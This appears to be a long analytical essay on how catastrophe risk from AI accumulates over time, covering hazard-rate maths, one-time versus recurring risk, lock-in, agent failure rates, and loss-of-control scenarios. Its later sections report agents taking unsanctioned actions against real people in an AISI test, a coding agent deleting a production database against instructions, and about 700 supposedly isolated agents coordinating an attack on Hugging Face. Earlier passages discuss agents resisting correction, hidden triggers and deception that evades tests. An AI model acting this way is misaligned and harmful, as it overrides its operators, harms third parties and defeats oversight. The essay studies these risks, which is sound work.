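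Sozou showed that this can be reasonable for someone who doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose the person's belief about the rate follows an exponential distribution with average k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging the survival curve e^(−λt) over every possible rate λ gives

chance of surviving to time t = 1/(1 + kt)

This curve is a hyperbola, and the effective rate after t years is k/(1 + kt). With an average of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving t years is 100/(100 + t). A risk that falls from 1/100 to 1/101, 1/102 and so on gives almost the same curve, so a constant but unknown risk can look just like one in steady decline. Catastrophe is still certain in unlimited time, because every possible rate above zero eventually leads to it.

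The proof doesn't show that people discount for this reason, nor does it depend on their doing so. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked 31 students in Tokyo how sure they were of receiving money after delays of up to 25 years. Their confidence fell along a hyperbola as the delay grew. But the students who discounted rewards most for that uncertainty were not reliably the ones who discounted delayed money most, so impatience probably plays a part too.

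The table compares three beliefs with the same average yearly risk of about 0.5 per cent.

| Chance of surviving | Risk known to be 0.5% | Sozou's exponential belief | Even odds of 1% and 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 100 years | 60.5% | 66.6% | 68.3% |
| 1,000 years | 0.7% | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 years | practically 0 | 2.0% | 45.2% |

An average estimate of the yearly risk is enough to estimate the chance of catastrophe over a decade, but it is nearly useless over ten millennia. Over very long periods, the chance depends on how much probability someone gives to very low yearly risks, which is the part of their belief that is hardest to check against evidence.

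### What a clean record shows

The obvious evidence about the yearly risk is that the catastrophe hasn't happened so far. Surgeons and drug makers often report that a complication has never occurred, so medicine has a standard way to interpret such records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* points out that when surgeons claim zero deaths in a series of operations, a death could still occur in a later one. It recommends a rule of thumb from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley.

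For n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a bad event, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, the left side is close to −pn, so p is about 3/n. A drug that harms none of 1,500 patients could still harm as many as one in 500. This approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. The same reasoning applies to runs of an AI agent.

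Hellman likens sixty-six years without nuclear war to sixty-six tails in a row, which gives an upper bound of about 4.5 per cent on the yearly risk. At that rate, war within a century is 99 per cent likely. In general, n years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a 95 per cent chance of one in the next n years, because the upper bound is the yearly risk at which n clean years have only a 5 per cent probability. Lowering the upper bound on a thousand-year risk to 5 per cent would take about 58,000 clean years.

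The 4.5 per cent is an upper bound, so people who use it as a cautious estimate in further calculations will exaggerate the danger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire and recommends starting from everything known about the event. The starting belief matters a great deal when there are no events to count. If every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely at first, sixty-six years without the event lead to an estimate of 1.5 per cent for the next year. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. Someone who initially thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent would arrive at 0.34 per cent.

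*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of any report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Natural and technological risks differ most in the length of their records.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied this reasoning to natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and causes nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ). They compared this chance at different rates with the chance at a negligible rate.

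Humanity's survival record would be one-tenth as likely under a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 as under a negligible risk, and a millionth as likely under a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000. They therefore consider the natural risk likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. (The 3/n rule gives about 1 in 67,000.) If the record covers the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back roughly two million years, the likely bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

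Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the natural risk adds up to only 0.7 per cent in a century and 7 per cent in a thousand years. The Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1 per cent a year is fourteen times higher, so if that rate is right, nearly all of the risk must come from dangers people have created.

The familiar objection to using this record is survivorship bias. Any species that develops the science to study its own past will find that it has survived, however dangerous its world. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the histories that nobody could live to observe the *anthropic shadow*. On this view, humanity's 200,000 years of survival may reflect luck rather than a low yearly risk.

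Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, their upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, even when the step normally takes billions of years. This is because the few species that reach the step in a very dangerous world must have reached it quickly. For example, if extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and developing science typically takes a million, the rare species that develop science will have taken about 1,000 years on average. Humans have a much longer history than that, which is still evidence against high extinction rates.

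The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer would see a long record whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (they say one in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky to survive has little reason to rule out similar luck in developing science early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also point out that some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so its timing was evidently not fixed to within a few thousand years.

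Fossils of other species are less affected by this problem, because humans would be here to study them whether or not those species had lasted. Mammal species typically go extinct at rates of no more than about two per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the bounds. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) rejects the objection entirely, arguing that unobservable catastrophes do not bias estimates from the historical record in the way the objection's supporters claim. The bound on natural extinction risk therefore looks fairly secure.

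### The short record of AI

This reassurance does not extend to AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and they caution against dismissing the dangers of later technologies, including artificial general intelligence. They use nuclear war as an example of a human-made risk. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis would put the extinction risk for 1962 at more than four times their weakest bound on natural risk.

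For AI, even ten years without a catastrophe would exclude only yearly risks above about 26 per cent. Someone who started with even odds on a yearly risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.001 per cent would still give the higher figure a 47 per cent chance of being right after those ten years. These calculations also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat the ten years as repeated trials of the same thing. Developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones and giving them new tasks, so a safe year with an older system is only weak evidence about the next system.

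The same turnover weakens the case for a falling effective rate. Long survival is reassuring only if people will go on facing the same risk they have survived. If each generation of AI brings a largely new level of risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 years falls from the 49.5 per cent given by a single coin toss towards the 2 per cent or less given by repeated tosses.

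## Is the danger from autonomous agents faced once or again and again?

Catastrophe becomes nearly certain over the centuries only if the risk recurs. It is easy to accept that the risk from nuclear weapons recurs, because the missiles remain in place. Autonomous agents are a harder case, and people who worry about them have at least three different views on how the risk is spread over time.

In the *one-time model*, nearly all the danger comes while people are building the first very capable agents. Those agents either take control or turn out to be safe and stay safe. In the *recurring model*, every new generation of systems brings another chance of failure. In the *lasting-vulnerability model*, society comes to depend so heavily on AI that a serious malfunction at any later time could cause a disaster.

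If every developer stopped building new systems tomorrow, the danger would only be postponed under the one-time model, but many of the future chances of failure would be removed under the recurring model. Stopping would help least in a society that was already vulnerable, because the systems running its power grid could still malfunction.

### One dangerous transition

A short exchange between commenters under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a forum post about methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks, shows where people disagree. One commenter assumed that an AI's influence over humanity, A, grows in proportion to its current size:

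dA/dt = γA

Here γ stands for misalignment, the gap between the system's goals and what people intended. If γ is zero, the AI's influence stays constant. If γ is even slightly above zero, its influence grows exponentially until it overwhelms people. The commenter admitted that this model was very simplistic but concluded that only perfect alignment would be safe for long.

However, the equation contains no chance. Its solution is A₀e^(γt), where A₀ is the AI's initial influence. If A₀ is a thousandth of the level at which people lose control, the AI reaches that level after about 6.9/γ years, which is 69 years if γ is 10 per cent a year and 691 years if it is 1 per cent. Because γ determines the outcome from the first day, the equation describes a one-time failure with a long delay rather than a new risk each year.

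Another commenter replied that "the risk is one-time, not compounding over time". A very influential AI might kill everyone, but if it didn't, people would probably go on to live long and healthy lives. The commenter argued that stable values are useful to almost any agent. An agent that wants to cure diseases can expect fewer cures if something changes its goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal, and its motives would not change at random every day.

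An agent's tendency to protect its goals is a good reason to expect the danger to come early, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. An agent with slightly wrong goals would protect them just as carefully, so it would resist correction. An agent that wants to keep its goals may also fail to, especially if it keeps learning. And the argument covers only agents that already exist. If another company builds a different agent ten years later, its goals will have to be right too, unless the earlier agents can prevent it from doing harm.

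### How the danger could return

Another reply in the same thread described several ways the risk might compound after all. An AI that upgrades itself or designs a more advanced successor faces the same problem its developers did, and could also make mistakes, though probably less obvious ones. A system might behave well nearly all the time but eventually meet a rare situation so unlike its training that it goes wrong and never recovers. Or a system that chooses its actions partly at random might give catastrophic strategies a tiny probability instead of ruling them out.

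Tiny probabilities can matter when a system acts very often. If an AI made a billion decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 31 per cent. But a single stray decision would rarely cause a catastrophe on its own. Taking over a country would presumably require a long series of harmful steps, and an agent that strayed by chance at one step would probably return to normal at the next. A rare trigger is more worrying because it could change the agent's behaviour permanently.

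The same reply conceded that one could still call this a one-shot risk, because developers either aligned the system properly when they created it or didn't, even if the effects might not be visible right away. That seems correct for a hidden trigger, since the flaw is there from the start. But people who can't see the flaw and don't know when the triggering situation will arise still face a risk every year.

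Selection could make AI systems more dangerous over time even if no individual system changed its goals. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on it. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, pass on their features and leave different numbers of copies. AI systems fit this description because developers carry features from one system to the next and customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

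According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, selection often favours "selfish" traits, which expand the influence of AI at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without any bad intention. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, so that people get better products but lose some control.

Even a small advantage can spread a trait widely. Suppose 1 per cent of systems have a trait that makes them harder to oversee, and each gets 10 per cent more copies per generation than a system without it. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so systems with the trait become the majority after 49 generations. If buyers or regulators disliked the trait enough to reverse the advantage, it would die out instead. Dogs are tamer than wolves because people chose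 which animals to breed, and for now people also choose which AI systems to copy. So Hendrycks's argument is strongest where competition pushes companies to accept less oversight in exchange for more capability. The argument doesn't give a probability of catastrophe per generation, but it is a reason to doubt that the probability will fall by itself.

### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go further and argue that selection makes catastrophe inevitable. *Substrate Needs Convergence* defines their theory as the claim that artificial general intelligence would gradually change under strong evolutionary pressure to expand itself, and would in the long term make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The theory is about fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which could mine, build and repair without people. The "substrate" is the physical material of the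 machines, which needs different conditions from living cells. For example, a foundry can run at temperatures that would kill its workers.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* presents substrate-needs convergence as the complement of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence comes from inside a system, as it looks for useful steps towards its goals, while substrate-needs convergence comes from outside, through the machines' countless effects on their surroundings. Some of these effects happen to help the parts that caused them last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common without anyone planning it. Landry and Ellen hold that no control system could simulate, detect and correct all these effects, and that over time the uncorrected ones would turn the environment into what the machines need. They conclude that the only way to be safe is never to build such a system.

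A reader of *The Control Problem*, a post that credits Landry with all its technical reasoning, found the scenario plausible but not logically necessary, because machines could, for instance, use the rest of the solar system. The reply was that robots deciding where to build is explicit planning, whereas the theory is about selection that happens without a plan.

This answers the point about the solar system but leaves the question of necessity open. A control system can keep people alive by holding a limited set of conditions, such as temperature and breathable air, within a range people can tolerate. It doesn't have to correct every effect of every machine. Showing that such control must fail would require comparing how fast selection produces harmful effects with how fast the controls remove them. Without those rates, "eventually" could mean fifty years or a billion. Another forum post,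 *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, summarises the theory without taking a side, though its author became less sceptical while studying it. The theory is best treated as a conjecture about why risk might not fall.

### Twenty generations at 2 per cent

The cumulative risk from successive generations of agents depends on what the generations have in common. Suppose each of twenty generations has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the generations are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so the cumulative risk is about 33 per cent.

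Now suppose that either all twenty generations share one hidden flaw or none of them has it. In the simplest version, the flaw has a 2 per cent chance of existing, and if it exists, it causes a catastrophe in the first generation. The cumulative risk is then 2 per cent, because the later generations add no new danger.

A more realistic flaw might exist for a long time before anything triggers it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that every generation has the flaw, and that each flawed generation has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the trigger. The risk in the first generation is still 2 per cent. Over twenty generations, the cumulative risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 18 per cent, and it can never exceed 20 per cent.

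If safety improves, the total is even lower. If the chance of failure starts at 2 per cent and falls by a fifth with each generation, the cumulative risk is 9.5 per cent after twenty generations and hardly rises after that.

| Assumption about failures | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each time | 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 86.7% |
| One shared flaw that causes failure at once | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
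| One shared flaw with a rare trigger | 2% | 8.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| Independent, falling by a fifth each time | 2% | 6.5% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

The risk could also rise, because later agents will be more capable and companies may give them more responsibility. If the chance of failure grew by a tenth with each generation, the cumulative risk over twenty generations would be about 70 per cent.

Adding developers has a similar effect to adding generations. Five companies that each release twenty generations make a hundred attempts, which brings the total risk to 87 per cent if the attempts are independent. But the companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Charlie Steiner's warning that different projects to build artificial general intelligence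 "are not independent random variables". He argues that a team whose first attempt fails will fail again unless it understands what went wrong.

Shared flaws therefore lower the cumulative risk for a given risk per generation, but they also make it harder to recover from a failure. If one company's agent goes wrong because of a flaw that all the others share, people can't rely on the others to stop it. In the extreme case, a million copies of a single system with a hidden trigger could all fail together, so counting them as a million separate chances would overstate how often failure happens and understate how bad it would be.

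### A society that stays vulnerable

The most detailed case for a lasting danger comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works to see what people mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost. They then divided events into three degrees by severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

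| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, notably human extinction | 4 |

In a 2011 assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation to $1.4 billion. Deviations have already happened. For example, one coding system deleted a company's entire production database after the user had told it to change nothing. The researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for the two degrees above Deviation. In one of the Bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out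 of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists and recovery is slow.

The counts show what writers have described in detail, which may differ from what is likely. The researchers gave no probabilities, and they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so a short disaster and a long one of equal cost look the same on their graph. They left out human disempowerment, which can also be an existential catastrophe, because it was too uncertain for their method.

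Stix and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more capable, commercial and strategic pressure will make companies and governments want to use them in more sensitive places, with more tools and permissions. Some systems may also gain access that nobody meant to give them. Stix and colleagues think this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, everything they need to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. They compare this state to a fully assembled bomb waiting for a spark.

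The trigger would be a malfunction, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended. For example, users found that a rare string of letters made the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. When asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Pure malfunctions matter to the argument because they could still happen after researchers had solved alignment.

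Once society is vulnerable, Stix and colleagues consider it highly improbable that no such malfunction will ever happen, since every system would have to work perfectly for its whole service life. Nobody could prove beforehand that they all would. After a malfunction, loss of control might come immediately or remain "suspended" for a time, perhaps because safeguards are holding or because an AI is still gathering resources. Each time a system's abilities, permissions or surroundings change, its risk changes and society faces the same possibilities again. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the chance of a malfunction is zero.

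The premises don't quite support this conclusion. If the risk falls fast enough, catastrophe isn't certain, even if the risk never reaches zero. Stix and colleagues also rely on the precautionary principle, saying that because people can't rule out an eventual loss of control, they should assume it will happen. That may be a sensible rule for designing safeguards, but it isn't evidence about how likely a loss of control is.

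The severity of a loss of control also matters. Suppose that in a vulnerable society there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a serious malfunction, that one malfunction in ten gets past the safeguards and causes some loss of control, and that one in ten of those leads to extinction. Over a century, the risk of some loss of control is 39 per cent, but the risk of extinction is about 5 per cent. These figures probably overstate the danger, because they leave out what people would learn from the disasters they survive. After a Bounded disaster, governments might withdraw AI systems from critical roles. If they ended the vulnerability after twenty years, the risk of any loss of control would be 9.5 per cent instead of 39.

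The practical advice is more convincing than the claim of near certainty. The researchers recommend keeping AI systems out of unsuitable high-stakes roles and limiting their tools and permissions to what each task requires. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, they recommend a "perennial" effort to hold off loss of control through testing, close monitoring and emergency plans. In the example above, the restrictions would reduce the number of vulnerable years, and the monitoring would reduce the share of malfunctions that get past the safeguards.

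### Lock-in as an end to the risk

If some arrangement became permanent, the danger might stop recurring. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions of this kind of permanence. Under a broad definition, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level, run by artificial general intelligence and with unchanging values.

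Riedel later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Older institutions changed because people died and their successors wanted different things. An AI institution could store its founding values as digital minds, correct copying errors and keep the copies in many places.

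But perfect storage doesn't prevent all change. The authors acknowledge that AI systems' values might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, in which case new experiences could shift them. To limit this, they suggest that the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions, reset its working systems often, and have many systems vote. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to.

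Voting works very well against random drift. If each of eleven systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about six in a million. But if one flaw affects all eleven, the chance stays at 5 per cent however many systems vote. The authors accept that some inputs might make AI systems behave badly systematically, and propose testing to find these inputs. If testing failed, a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from new situations, even if that meant halting philosophical or technological progress.

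The institution would also have to survive outside threats, so the argument depends on the assumption that it starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution. Under this assumption, Hendrycks and *AGI and Lock-in* can both be right, because selection drives change when many systems compete, and a dominant institution could end the competition.

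Lock-in is harder to reconcile with substrate-needs convergence. If Landry and Ellen are right that nobody could control the physical side effects of a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, no institution that depended on such an ecosystem could keep its promises to people for a million years. Neither side has shown enough to settle this. Error correction is well understood for digital information, but that doesn't cover physical effects such as a factory's pollution of a river. Still, an institution that could monitor the whole planet would be much better at noticing a poisoned river than any government today.

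The blog post *Weak point in “most important century”*, which drew on Riedel's earlier notes, called its own case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and listed it among the weakest points of a longer argument. The later paper supplies many of the missing steps, but is mainly about what would be feasible. It says that people might never choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. It also allows that sufficiently reflective institutions might all converge on similar behaviour, which would make their starting values matter less.

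Lock-in would also be a gamble, because a permanent institution with badly chosen values would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose each generation of agents carries an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that after five generations people could create a lock-in that ended this risk for good. If only the following fifteen generations mattered, the lock-in would give better odds of avoiding catastrophe as long as its own chance of going permanently wrong was below 26 per cent. If the following ninety-five generations mattered, it would give better odds even with an 85 per cent chance of going wrong. Before accepting odds like that, people should want strong evidence that the risk would stay at 2 per cent for ninety-five generations.

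### What evidence would tell the models apart

The timing of failures would help show which model is right. If the risk is one-time, the danger should peak when agents first become capable enough to take control, then fade after people have lived with them for some time. If the risk recurs, each new generation should fail in ways that earlier fixes did not prevent. If society is vulnerable, even agents that nobody has updated should keep causing serious trouble, and more of it as they gain permissions. Developers could check by keeping some old agents in service and comparing their failure rates with those of new agents on the same tasks.

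Researchers could also test whether generations share flaws by planting a harmless flaw in one system, having that system help to train a successor, and checking whether the successor has it. If successors usually inherit the flaw, treating the generations as independent would be a mistake. If they lose it but develop unrelated flaws, independence would be closer to the truth. Clean records are also more informative when flaws are shared. In the example of a shared flaw with a rare trigger, ten safe generations would lower the probability of the flaw from 20 to 8 per cent. If every generation had a known and independent 2 per cent risk, ten safe generations would not change the estimated risk for the eleventh.

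Researchers can look for selection by checking whether the systems that spread fastest are also the hardest to oversee, and for lasting vulnerability by checking whether people can still manage without AI. A hospital or port could switch off its AI systems for a day and measure how long staff took to restore normal service. If recovery took longer or the drills became more dangerous every year, society would be moving towards the state that Stix and colleagues describe.

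The recurring model currently seems the best fit for the next few decades, because several companies are competing and keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, although these systems share some flaws. This competition is much weaker support for a constant risk over a thousand years, because in that time people might stop the race, create some form of lock-in or suffer a catastrophe from another source.

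All of these tests could miss an agent that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Its record would be clean until then, so the record couldn't show whether the danger was about to end or begin. Researchers would have to examine the agent's inner workings to find out, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that detecting deception this way isn't yet possible.

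## What do failure rates per run of today's agents tell us?

Researchers have no AI catastrophes to count, but they have recorded many ordinary failures by running agents on the same tasks thousands of times. These records show how small chances of failure add up over a long piece of work. Some recent tests also measure how often agents take actions that nobody approved, which are closer to the danger than ordinary failures. All these rates are per run or per minute of work, so estimating a yearly risk of catastrophe from them takes several more steps.

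### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from task length, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

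Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler description of the same data. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

This is a constant hazard rate, measured per minute of work instead of per year, and T acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes day-long tasks 50% of the time completes two-day tasks 25% of the time. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

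The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's tests, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People fit the constant-hazard model less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but they managed over 20%.

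### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, gives about 0.6 as the typical value for agents. At that value, the hazard falls by about 24 per cent each time the elapsed task time doubles.

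The table applies the formula to three workers who all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human shape (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| 1 hour | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6.3% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

A lower k makes agents more likely to succeed at very long tasks but less reliable on short ones. The 99% horizon, which matters for work where mistakes have serious consequences, would be almost nine minutes with a constant hazard and about half a minute with a k of 0.6.

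The choice of curve matters just as much. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve. Both curves fit almost equally well in the middle of the data, where agents succeed about as often as they fail. In Hamilton's comparison, each was the better fit for seven models. But at the 99% level, failures are so rare that the result depends mostly on the shape of the chosen curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data don't show which curve is better.

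The hazard may appear to fall only because some tasks are harder per minute than others. A mixture of constant but different hazards can look like a falling one, as with the fleet of hard drives. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 across many tasks could come from individual tasks with any shape of 0.6 or above, including tasks where the hazard rises.

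Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at tasks of a certain length. If it has a 50 per cent chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time. METR's data fit the second pattern better. According to Nguyen and Fithian, whose work Zhao cites, all the runs of a given task by a given model had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

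Zhao used this agreement to estimate the hazard within tasks and found no good evidence that it falls. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, the estimates suggested that the hazard rises. In the newer dataset, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which can't be confirmed from the data.

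Two other studies report that agents get worse over long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the hazard accelerates, and advises companies to plan for less reliability than a constant failure rate would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and concludes that most declined faster than a constant rate would imply. One model succeeded at 76 per cent of short tasks and 22 per cent of tasks about four times as long, where a constant rate predicts 33 per cent. But the average across all ten models fell from 76 to 51 per cent, a slower decline than a constant rate predicts.

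Failure compounds over the length of a task, but researchers with data from tens of thousands of runs still disagree about whether the failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on. No comparable data exist for the yearly risk of AI catastrophe.

### Unsanctioned actions

Failing a task is different from causing harm. An agent that gives up on a programming problem fails without hurting anyone, while another may complete its task by doing something its operators would never have allowed. The rates of failure and harm could move in opposite directions, since a more capable agent fails less often but has more ways to do damage.

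The clearest public rate for unsanctioned actions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in July that included 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no real-world harm from them.

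Ten in 122 is 8.2 per cent. If every run had that risk and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such incident in ten runs would be 1 − 0.918^10, or about 57 per cent. The rates differed widely between models, though.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Chance of at least one in ten independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 90% |
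| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 25% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 57% |

The 57 per cent therefore describes a mixture of models that nobody would use in those proportions. The zero in the third row is also uncertain, because 44 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6.6 per cent per run, which would mean nearly a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten runs.

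The runs were not independent either. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and that later agents found and used things earlier ones had left behind. If one run makes the next more likely to go wrong, ten affected runs are much weaker evidence about the underlying rate than ten unrelated ones.

We also can't assume that the 8.2 per cent rate applies to normal use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

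Some of these conditions may matter less than they seem to. One hopeful explanation was that the agents thought their targets were part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI tested this in a follow-up study. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the earlier run, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model's attack rate didn't fall. But these trials began from a run that had already gone wrong, so they measure whether the model would stop, not how often it would start. Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

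The only figure from everyday business use is harder to interpret. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, in which 49.8 per cent had confirmed or suspected at least one unintended or unauthorised agent action in their organisation over the past year. The figure includes suspected incidents, and the research came from Salt Security, which sells protection against such problems. To turn it into a failure rate per run, we would also need to know how many runs each organisation made. Half of the organisations would have at least one incident a year at a rate of 0.007 per cent per run if each made 10,000 independent runs, or at 0.7 per cent if each made a hundred.

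To estimate the risk of catastrophe from the rate of unsanctioned actions, we also need to know what share of such actions would end in catastrophe. None of AISI's 19 did, but 19 harmless cases could not rule out a share of 15 per cent, even if they had been independent. The true share is surely far smaller, but our reasons for thinking so have to come from outside these tests.

### Seven hundred agents, one attack

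Linked failures were much more striking in another incident that month. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, some of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

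The failure rate in this episode depends on what we count. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a rate of 58 per cent among the agents that had found a way to communicate. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents in all, the rate would be about 2 per cent. Someone could also count the whole episode as a single failure in a single experiment. None of these counts gives the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company.

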